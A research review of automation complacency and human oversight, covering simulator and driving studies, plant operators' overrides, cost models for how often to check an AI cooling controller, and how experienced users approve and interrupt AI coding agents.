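Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to run a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

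For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with a changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also doing something else.

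Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and reached the same conclusion. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. This is discouraging for cooling plants, where operators are experienced but usually have several other jobs to do.

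The participants in the 1993 experiment met repeated failures within two hours, whereas an AI controller may run for months without a serious one. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to the AI controller's conditions by making the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks missed the failure more often than people who only had to monitor, and more of them missed it late in the session than early.

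In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied how people monitor automation with realistic reliability. Participants flew by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as people gained experience with it, and when the displays took more mental effort to check. The effect of mental effort is a concern for AI controllers, because judging a dozen interacting settings is harder than noticing that a gauge has left its normal range.

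Participants' trust also rose with the system's reliability, and their monitoring declined as trust rose. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it, and used it more often were worse monitors overall. This does not prove that trust causes poor monitoring, since a reliable system could produce both.

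Single-failure experiments are realistic, but each participant provides only one yes-or-no result, so researchers need many participants to measure a detection rate precisely. They also can't tell from a miss alone whether the person didn't look or looked without noticing. Eye tracking may help distinguish the two. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that people's eyes move differently when they have disengaged from a supervisory task than when they have become less vigilant.

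### Can it be sensible to check less often?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they write that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone watching many displays will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible, and it makes sense to spend less time on a display that rarely shows a problem. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to set a standard for how often a sensible operator would check, then show that people check less often than that.

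A simple standard balances the cost of checking against the cost of finding failures late. Suppose each check costs c, including the operator's time and any delayed work. The AI controller fails f times an hour on average, and each failure costs L for every hour it goes unnoticed.

If the operator checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure can come at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and costs LT/2. The total cost per hour is therefore

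c/T + fLT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking but increases the cost of failures. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + fL/2 = 0

Solving this for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(fL))

Suppose a check costs $5 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour. The operator should check every hour if the controller fails once in 100 hours, but only every ten hours if it fails once in 10,000. A controller that fails a hundredth as often needs a tenth as many checks.

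With the more reliable controller, the total cost falls from $10 to $1 an hour. But each failure goes unnoticed for an average of five hours instead of half an hour, and costs $5,000 instead of $500. An operator who follows the best possible schedule could therefore look negligent to anyone who investigates a single failure.

The same problem affects experiments. Suppose a researcher counts a failure as detected only if the operator finds it within 30 minutes. An operator who checks every hour will detect half of the failures, and one who checks every ten hours will detect 5%, even though both are checking as often as they should.

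Small departures from the best interval cost little. With the more reliable controller, checking every 20 hours instead of every 10 raises the total cost from $1 to $1.25 an hour, while checking every 100 hours raises it to about $5. By this standard, an operator who checks every 100 hours is clearly complacent, but the loss from checking every 20 hours is too small to count as complacency.

### How well the experiments fit this standard

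Much of the laboratory evidence is compatible with people checking as often as is sensible. Operators with other tasks have to neglect something to make each check, so they should check less often. If the neglected work raises the cost of a check from $5 to $20, the best interval between checks doubles. When monitoring is the only task, operators give up almost nothing by checking, so they should watch all the time, and the participants in the 1993 experiment did very well in that condition.

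People also seem to take the stakes into account. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers gave an automated car an average trust rating of 3.77 during a high-risk drive and 5.72 during a low-risk one. A higher L should lead people to check more often, and the lower trust is at least consistent with that.

The difference between constant and changing reliability is harder to explain this way. Some of the constant routines in the 1993 experiment were unreliable, and these failed more often than a routine that was unreliable only half of the time. That gave the people using them more reason to check, yet participants with constant routines did worse as a group. Perhaps people who had seen the routine change expected it to change again. If so, people may check an AI controller that has behaved the same way for months less often than its failure rate alone would justify.

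*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared people's behaviour with an explicit standard. Its model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave higher penalties to people with constant, highly reliable automation, which supports the claim that they were complacent.

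But in that model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. In the formula above, automation that fails a quarter as often needs only half as many checks. The same behaviour could therefore count as complacent under one set of assumptions and sensible under the other. Researchers are still developing standards for how closely people should monitor automation. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) applies optimal supervision to drivers who multitask.

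### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, every unnoticed hour costs the same, but some faults do little harm at first and far more later. Suppose a cooling fault does no damage for two hours and then destroys equipment worth $1 million. If the controller has such a fault once in 10,000 hours and the operator checks every ten hours, 80% of the faults will go unnoticed for more than two hours, and the expected loss is $80 an hour. Checking every two hours costs $2.50 an hour and prevents the loss, as long as the operator can correct the fault immediately.

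For faults of this kind, the longest safe delay should determine the interval, even if the controller is very reliable. The formula also treats a rare large loss as equal to many small ones with the same average cost, so a company that could not survive the large loss has reason to check more often.

Operators also don't know f and have to estimate it from experience. An operator who believes that a controller fails once in 10,000 hours will check every ten hours. If it really fails once in 100 hours, the total cost is about $50 an hour, compared with $10 if the operator checked every hour.

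A month without a failure is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, and none occurs in N hours, the standard 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N per hour. After 720 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 240 hours. At that rate, the best interval between checks is about an hour and a half. To justify checking every ten hours on this kind of evidence, the controller would have to run for 30,000 hours, almost three and a half years, without a failure.

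Few AI controllers stay the same for that long, and engineers retrained BCOOLER every day. The failure rate can also change after someone replaces a sensor or when the weather changes, so an average over a mild spring could be a poor guide to the first hot week of summer.

Checking less often also makes it harder to learn the true failure rate, because the operator may never know about a fault that clears up between checks. An operator who rarely checks will therefore count fewer failures, conclude that the controller is more reliable than it is, and feel justified in checking even less. Automatic fault logging would prevent this, but only for faults that software can recognise.

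Finally, the formula assumes that a check always reveals a failure. If each check reveals it with probability p, the best interval becomes

T = √((2c/(fL)) · p/(2 − p))

With p at one half, the best interval falls from one hour to about 35 minutes. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault. An operator who mistakes a bad setting for a clever one today will probably make the same mistake tomorrow, and more frequent checks won't help.

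### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Researchers have also studied the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. That degree rose when Google's cooling system went from recommending settings in 2016 to applying them in 2018.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies that compared degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed and had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

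Few of the 18 studies involved professional operators in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected harm to performance after a failure.

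Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect in the same issue of the journal. They argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulator, a valve in the plant would fail to close, but the procedure system kept working. Working software could plausibly help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice.

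They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.

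The objection about the valve is the most important one for AI controllers. If a pump breaks while the AI controller is working properly, the nuclear experiment is probably the better guide, since it used professionals and a realistic plant. If the AI controller itself chooses bad settings, the 18 earlier studies are closer to that situation, even though most of their participants were not operators.

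Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect occurs in real workplaces is still an open question. In a response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning write that twenty years of realistic simulator studies have led them to rely more on prototypes and experiments than on models "of questionable predictive value". An experiment in which licensed crews face a failure of the automation itself would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the existing data.

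The dispute matters less for plants that replace rules with an AI controller, because the rules already chose the settings automatically. The degree of automation therefore hardly changes, but the settings become harder to check. An operator who knows the rules can work out which settings they should produce on a given day, but nobody can do this in their head for ten neural networks.

### Drivers' attention over four weeks

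Laboratory experiments last a few hours, so they can't show how people's attention changes over weeks of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, has studied this with MIT's AgeLab by lending instrumented cars to volunteers.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. Their Volvos had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. Drivers could use the system whenever they liked. Analysts used video to measure the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on distracting activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

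Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups according to the version they used:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
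| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but the share of time they were distracted while using it more than tripled in the second half of the month. This suggests that drivers grew complacent with experience, but the evidence is thin. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% distraction rate represents roughly nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on activities like eating and grooming.

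The confidence intervals are wide, so the true change could be small or more than tenfold. For group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the second half as in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 11.2. For group B, they were 4.4 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.8.

Group C provided far more data and showed a different pattern. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice as much as in manual driving, and this barely changed over the month. Several differences might explain this. Group C drove more on highways and had newer software, and its training emphasised the benefits of automation, while groups A and B heard more about the limitations. The study can't separate these explanations, but an enthusiastic introduction may reduce people's attention before they have even used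 the system.

Some of this distraction may have been a sensible choice. A driver who wants to eat might wait for an easy stretch of road and turn on Pilot Assist first. In group B, distraction fell in manual driving and rose with Pilot Assist, as it would if drivers had put off eating until the system was on. But drivers using Pilot Assist still have to notice hazards and failures, and group B's average episode of distraction with it grew from 6 seconds to 20. At the study's average speed of 62 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in 20 seconds, although a driver who is eating will usually glance up.

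IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported the result that prompted this study. Among ten Volvo drivers, disengagement became more than twice as likely over a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the video and raised the figure to more than three times. The earlier result isn't separate confirmation, because those ten drivers became group A.

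### When drivers learn to satisfy the monitor

Many cars try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system checked attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more prominent warnings, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

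The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell 64%. Judged by escalated warnings alone, the drivers would seem to have become more attentive.

The video recordings showed that from ten seconds before a reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They had learned that a quick nudge of the wheel stopped the reminder. They also took their hands off again sooner once it had stopped.

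The reminders were also a poor sign of inattention, since about half of them came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The study measured disengagement only in the seconds around each warning, so its results may not represent the rest of the drive. The sample was also small enough for a few people to dominate it, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. Even so, the results are a warning for any plant that counts acknowledged alarms or signed checklists as evidence of supervision. An operator can acknowledge an alarm without looking at the plant, just as the drivers nudged the wheel without looking at the road.

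Few studies follow people over repeated use and then test them with a real failure. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* followed 22 drivers over several trips with a reliable system, which failed at the end of the last trip. Their trust grew a little in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed, 19 of the 22 intervened only after they had passed a speed-limit sign and were already driving too fast. Eight of these 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit an obstacle.

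A levelling off in trust therefore did not mean that drivers were ready to intervene. But these figures alone can't show that the reliable drives made people slower, because some drivers would have reacted late even if the system had failed on the first day. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to expose some drivers to a failure on their first drive and others to the same failure after weeks of trouble-free use.

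## When do plant operators take control back, and are they right?

A common problem in industrial plants is that operators switch automation off and leave it off, whereas drivers tend to watch a reliable system less closely once they get used to it. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated milk plant to study what makes operators take control back.

### Trust and self-confidence

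The plant pasteurised milk and had three automatic controllers. Participants could take manual control from them or give it back. The researchers introduced faults and recorded how participants divided the work between themselves and the automation. Participants also rated how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with this plant. In the first, a fault affected participants' trust gradually, over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together matched how participants used the automation. A statistical model based on the two ratings and each person's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three controllers. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used different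 faults.

These percentages probably overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence, because they include the individual biases, which matched people's general attitudes to automation. The model also used past values to predict later ones, so part of its accuracy may come from people staying in the mode they were already in.

Researchers often summarise the finding by saying that people choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and manual control otherwise. If two operators both rated their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10, the one who rated their own skill at 8 would take over and the one who rated it at 5 wouldn't. Lee and See's later review, *Trust in automation*, describes a looser tendency, in which operators with high self-confidence and low trust are more inclined towards manual control, and those with low self-confidence towards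 automatic control.

Both ratings can be wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation was based on participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves. Subtracting one rating from the other predicts that they would take over from such a controller, though it would gain them nothing.

A cooling operator who overrides the AI usually hands control to rule-based automation, so confidence in the rules probably matters more than self-confidence. The milk plant study couldn't test this, because its fallback was always a person. But an operator who has worked with the same rules for ten years may well trust them more than neural networks, even if the networks perform better.

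### Why operators are slow to give control back

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that participants switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their reluctance.

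Lee and See suggest that one reason trust may not fully recover after a fault is that an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have run it, and so gets no new evidence that it works. They describe a fault's effect on trust as exponential, with the largest change at first and the rest spread over time.

Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 and their self-confidence is 6. A brief fault cuts their trust to 5. If each trouble-free run then closes a quarter of the gap, trust after n runs is

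T = 8 − 3 × 0.75ⁿ

After two runs, trust is 6.3, again above the operator's self-confidence. But an operator who switched to manual after the fault sees no automatic runs, so n stays at zero and trust stays at 5. A fault of a few minutes can therefore lead to an override that lasts for months. Running the AI controller in shadow mode would provide some of the missing evidence, because the operator could compare its proposed settings with the rules' settings, but it wouldn't show how the plant would have responded to the AI's settings.

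Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found in two experiments with a simulated plant that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators may see such signs in a controller like BCOOLER, which tried an exploratory setting about 14 times a day. In the experiments, distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of that component, but not to independent components. An operator who distrusts how an AI controller runs the pumps may therefore come to distrust its water temperature settings too.

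Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and in Lee's fourth experiment, people checked automation they did not trust more often. The same operator may therefore neglect one controller and be quick to override another.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant and repeated their experiment with 12 students. Across this and later experiments, failures had relatively small effects on trust in the plant, and error-free running after a fault could restore lost trust.

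Experienced professionals may also trust a tool in some situations and not in others, which a single trust rating would not show. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed British air traffic controllers and interviewed 12 of them about their software, which warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never real, and that users had to get good at weeding these out. Another found a tool "spot on" 90% of the time and took extra care in situations where it had caused trouble before. Controllers also shared tips about the tools with each other.

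These controllers kept using the software but discounted its warnings where they knew it was weak, which they could do because ignoring one warning left the rest of the tool running. If an AI control system can only be turned on or off as a whole, an operator who distrusts it on hot afternoons has to either accept all of its settings or turn it off.

### Feedback loops left in manual

Around 2000, Honeywell, which sells industrial control systems, collected data on 26,000 feedback loops in refineries, paper mills and similar plants. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* classifies 36% of them as "open loop", meaning that the loop was in manual mode or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the time sampled.

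The 36% is therefore not a count of overrides. An output can reach its limit without an operator deciding anything, and some loops are idle by design, such as those used only during start-up. Desborough and Miller add that many loops in manual were obsolete or couldn't run automatically because of an operating problem.

Nash (2020), the president of a company that sells loop-monitoring software, found a lower figure in data from 116 plants. About 14% of the loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were outside it occasionally. Nash sees this as a large improvement on 1993, when the head of another firm put the share of loops in manual at more than 30%. But the 1993 figure was based on one firm's impressions from its projects, and the 116 plants were all customers for monitoring software, so they probably maintained their loops better than most plants do.

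Operators may also switch modes very often without leaving a loop in manual for long. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* describes a chemical plant where, in 2013, each operator switched between automatic and manual about 65 times a day, or about every seven minutes if the figure covers an eight-hour shift. The average at comparable plants was about 40. Yokogawa sells control systems and had a reason to emphasise the problem, but even at 40 switches a day, taking control back is a routine part of the job.

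These figures record the mode of a loop, not how well it worked beforehand, so they are weak evidence about overrides of loops that have long worked well. Nash's account of the causes suggests that many of the loops were working poorly. Operators tend to take over when a critical loop is running near a limit, or when production has changed and nobody has adjusted the controller to match. They also often say they feel safer in control. Operators could override troublesome loops often and still be complacent about reliable ones.

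### Advanced controllers that operators switch off

Model predictive control is more like the AI controller, since it chooses setpoints for many feedback loops at once. It often runs the plant close to its limits because the plant makes the most money there. If operators switch it off, the feedback loops keep running and the operators choose the setpoints themselves.

Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of these controllers were inoperative. Operators had made a similar share ineffective by narrowing the limits within which the controller could act. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) reports higher use, with the controllers running 86% of the time on average in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. It also reports that 25% of installations fail within months, and another 40% within about three years if they lack adequate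 support and monitoring.

Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that companies that don't regularly maintain their models turn off about 65% of APC projects in the second and third years. This may be largely the 2006 article's estimate repeated rather than independent confirmation, because the 2020 article cites the 2006 one, whose two failure rates add up to 65%. The 2006 article doesn't explain where its failure rates came from.

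These controllers offer the most relevant industrial evidence on operators overriding a system that had performed well. Some worked well for a year or two before operators turned them off. Often the plant had changed and the model no longer fitted it. A dirty heat exchanger can be enough to cause this, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Operators evidently notice at least some gradual declines, especially those that make their own work harder. But the figures count only controllers that somebody switched off. They would miss complacency, because a controller that got worse without anyone reacting would count as running.

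Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, says in *Switching off* that operators often have genuine reasons for taking back control. The controller may lack a limit that matters to them, or its model may be out of date. Other reasons have little to do with performance. Some operators missed the training because they were on leave, and some prefer to run the unit themselves. When one part of a large controller causes trouble, operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault.

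The problem Boder has seen most often is that operators narrow the software's limits, which is less visible than switching it off. At one oil refinery, operators gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimising software had almost nothing left to optimise, and eventually somebody turned it off. Operators could do the same to an AI controller that is allowed to choose any water temperature from 5.5°C to 11°C, by restricting it to between 6.9°C and 7.1°C. The screen would still show the controller as on and its uptime would be 100%, so uptime figures understate how much control operators have taken back.

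### Overrides that nobody removes

An override that was right when an operator made it can be wrong a month later. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a group of buildings where a power cut reset every system and cleared forgotten manual overrides. After adjustment for the weather, chiller load fell by 6% and the buildings' consumption by 8% to 25%.

utiliVisor had helped to optimise this system and had an interest in showing that the original settings were good. A power cut also resets other things, so not all of the saving necessarily came from the overrides. Still, the case shows how overrides can accumulate without anyone noticing. An override that wastes energy but keeps a building comfortable may set off no alarm, so a higher energy bill may be the only symptom. This is much like complacency about a reliable controller, except that what people failed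 to check was their own earlier decision.

Lin, Pritoni and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a building-software company, treat manual override as a fault, like a biased sensor, that software can correct automatically. This works well for an override that somebody forgot to release. But a technician may have turned a fan off to work inside it, and software that turns it back on could injure them. The software would need a record of why each override exists, and building management systems often don't keep one.

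### What data-centre operators say they would allow

Overrides are one sign of distrust, and a refusal to install AI control at all is another. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, asks operators each year where they would let an adequately trained AI make operational decisions. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, reports the answers for 2025, and Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, those for 2026:

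| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The fall in support for equipment control could easily be chance. Just over 600 people answered each year. If each group were a random sample of operators, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 1. The small rise for configuration changes is no more conclusive.

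The low level of support is better established than the change in support. About two-thirds of respondents would not let AI choose setpoints, although Smolaks considers it proven that AI control of cooling improves efficiency. Their objections include loss of control, decisions they can't inspect, and unclear accountability when something goes wrong.

However, these are statements of intention, so they can't show how often people override an AI controller once they have one. The survey also didn't specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots, since few organisations have experience with AI made for data centres. Opinions may change with use, as Google's operators asked for more automation after working with the AI's recommendations. But sceptical operators may be quick to override the controller and then see too little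 of it to change their minds.

### How many overrides would be justified?

Even a careful operator will mostly override correct decisions if the AI controller rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it makes an error in one decision out of 1,000. The operator overrides 90% of the errors, but also overrides 2% of the correct decisions because they look odd. At one decision every five minutes, 100,000 decisions take almost a year:

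| | Overridden | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| AI right | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 overrides, or about 4%, are justified. The operator is still a good judge, overriding 90% of the AI's errors and only 2% of its correct decisions. But correct decisions are so much more common than errors that this 2% accounts for the other 1,998 overrides.

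If the AI controller improved to one error in 10,000 decisions and the operator behaved the same way, fewer than 0.5% of the overrides would be justified. A manager who saw this figure fall might conclude that the operator's judgement had got worse, when only the AI had changed.

The same arithmetic applies to an alarm that signals when the operator should override. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) found that false alarms commonly lead people to stop using automation, often because the alarm's designers did not consider how rare the real problem was. With the error rates above, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false, and operators would have good reason to ignore them.

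Whether the overrides are worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let c be the cost of a needless override and L the loss that a justified one prevents. In the example, overriding pays if 90L is greater than 1,998c, which means that L has to be more than about 22 times c. In general, the condition is

L/c > f(1 − p)/(hp)

Here p is the AI's error rate, h is the share of its errors that the operator overrides, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the operator overrides.

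Suppose a needless override in a cooling plant wastes $10 of electricity. If each error that an override prevents would have cost $1,000 in damage, the operator's overrides save $90,000 and waste about $20,000, so they are worth making even though 96% of them are needless. If each error would have cost only $100, the overrides save $9,000 and still waste about $20,000, so the plant would do better without them.

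If a driver had the same habits, needless takeovers would outnumber justified ones by 22 to 1, so the driver would do much more harm than good if a needless takeover were as dangerous as a missed error.

The calculation for the cooling plant optimistically assumes that the rules prevent the whole loss from an error and that the operator is attentive. If the rules prevent only half the loss, an error has to do 44 times as much harm as a needless override for overriding to be worthwhile. If the operator checks less often and catches only 30% of the errors, but still overrides 2% of the correct decisions, the ratio has to be about 67.

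Forgotten overrides can also add a lot to the cost. Suppose a needless override normally lasts an hour and costs $10, but the operator forgets one in 100 and leaves it in place for a week. That one costs $1,680, which raises the average cost of a needless override from $10 to about $27. An error would then have to cost about $590, instead of $222, for overriding to be worthwhile. In this example, ending every override on time would save more money than halving the number of needless ones.

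### Do people improve on the decisions they override?

The industrial figures show how often operators take control back, but not how often they are right to do so. Better evidence on that comes from other kinds of work.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a software tool's stocking decisions. Giving them this power reduced profitability by almost 6% on average, though overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature ones.

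A likely explanation is that the software had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants' knowledge added useful information, whereas the records for mature products already contained most of what the merchants knew. If the same applies to cooling, operators' overrides should be most useful after an equipment change or during weather in which the AI controller has rarely operated, and least useful on an ordinary day.

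*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

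When operators adjust an AI controller's settings one at a time, their corrections will probably waste energy on average, because few people can find a better combination of a dozen setpoints than software that compares 100,000 of them.

Results from decision-aid experiments apply less well to an operator who hands the whole plant to rule-based automation. In most of these experiments, a person sees the AI's suggestion and makes the final choice in every case. An operator who switches to the rules only has to recognise when the AI is doing worse than the rules would. A person could be poor at choosing setpoints and still be good at judging when to switch, particularly if they can see a leak that no sensor detects.

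Experiments with decision aids also usually measure average performance over many similar cases, while overrides in a plant are mainly meant for rare, expensive failures. As in the base-rate example, an operator may be wrong in most overrides and still save the plant money. The merchants are a closer comparison than most laboratory participants because they were doing their own jobs and faced real losses, but a single stocking mistake could not do as much damage as the loss of a hall full of servers.

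Plant owners could measure the quality of overrides directly if they recorded the reason for each one and what happened afterwards, and estimated what the AI controller would have done instead. Without that estimate, a plant staying within its limits after an override is only weak evidence that the override was right, since it might have stayed within them anyway.

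## Do people keep stopping AI agents as they gain experience?

The studies of drivers lasted only weeks, and plant records rarely show how closely operators were watching. Records of AI coding agents are much fuller. These agents are language models that do programming work by reading and editing files and running commands. The software around them can log every approval and interruption, so its developer can compare new users with people who have used it hundreds of times.

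Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. With automatic approval on, it works like an AI controller, and the user can override it by interrupting. Google made a similar change when its cooling system went from recommending settings to applying them, but each Claude Code user decides when to switch.

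### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

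Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experience does not make people complacent about coding agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interrupting.

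The change in approval habits can explain the whole rise only under a strong assumption. Let a be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each step, and b the percentage with automatic approval. If neither rate changes with experience, and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5

0.6a + 0.4b = 9

The solution is a = 1 and b = 21, so people would have to interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval as without it. That is possible, but a smaller difference would mean that something else also contributed. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without automatic approval would show whether the difference is that large.

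### Other explanations for the rise

Experienced users may give the agent harder work. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its data show that people interrupt more often on complex tasks.

Longer turns would have a similar effect, because an agent that takes more actions gives its user more chances to interrupt. If the chance of interruption per action stays the same, 1.8 times as many actions per turn would be enough to raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found a larger difference between users, with about 5 actions typically following a novice's instruction and about 12 following an expert's.

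However, "expert" here means someone who knows the task well, not someone who has used Claude Code many times. Among similar tasks, the number of actions rose by only about 9% for each step on a five-level scale of expertise, or 41% from novice to expert. That would raise the interruption rate from 5% to about 7%, half of the observed increase.

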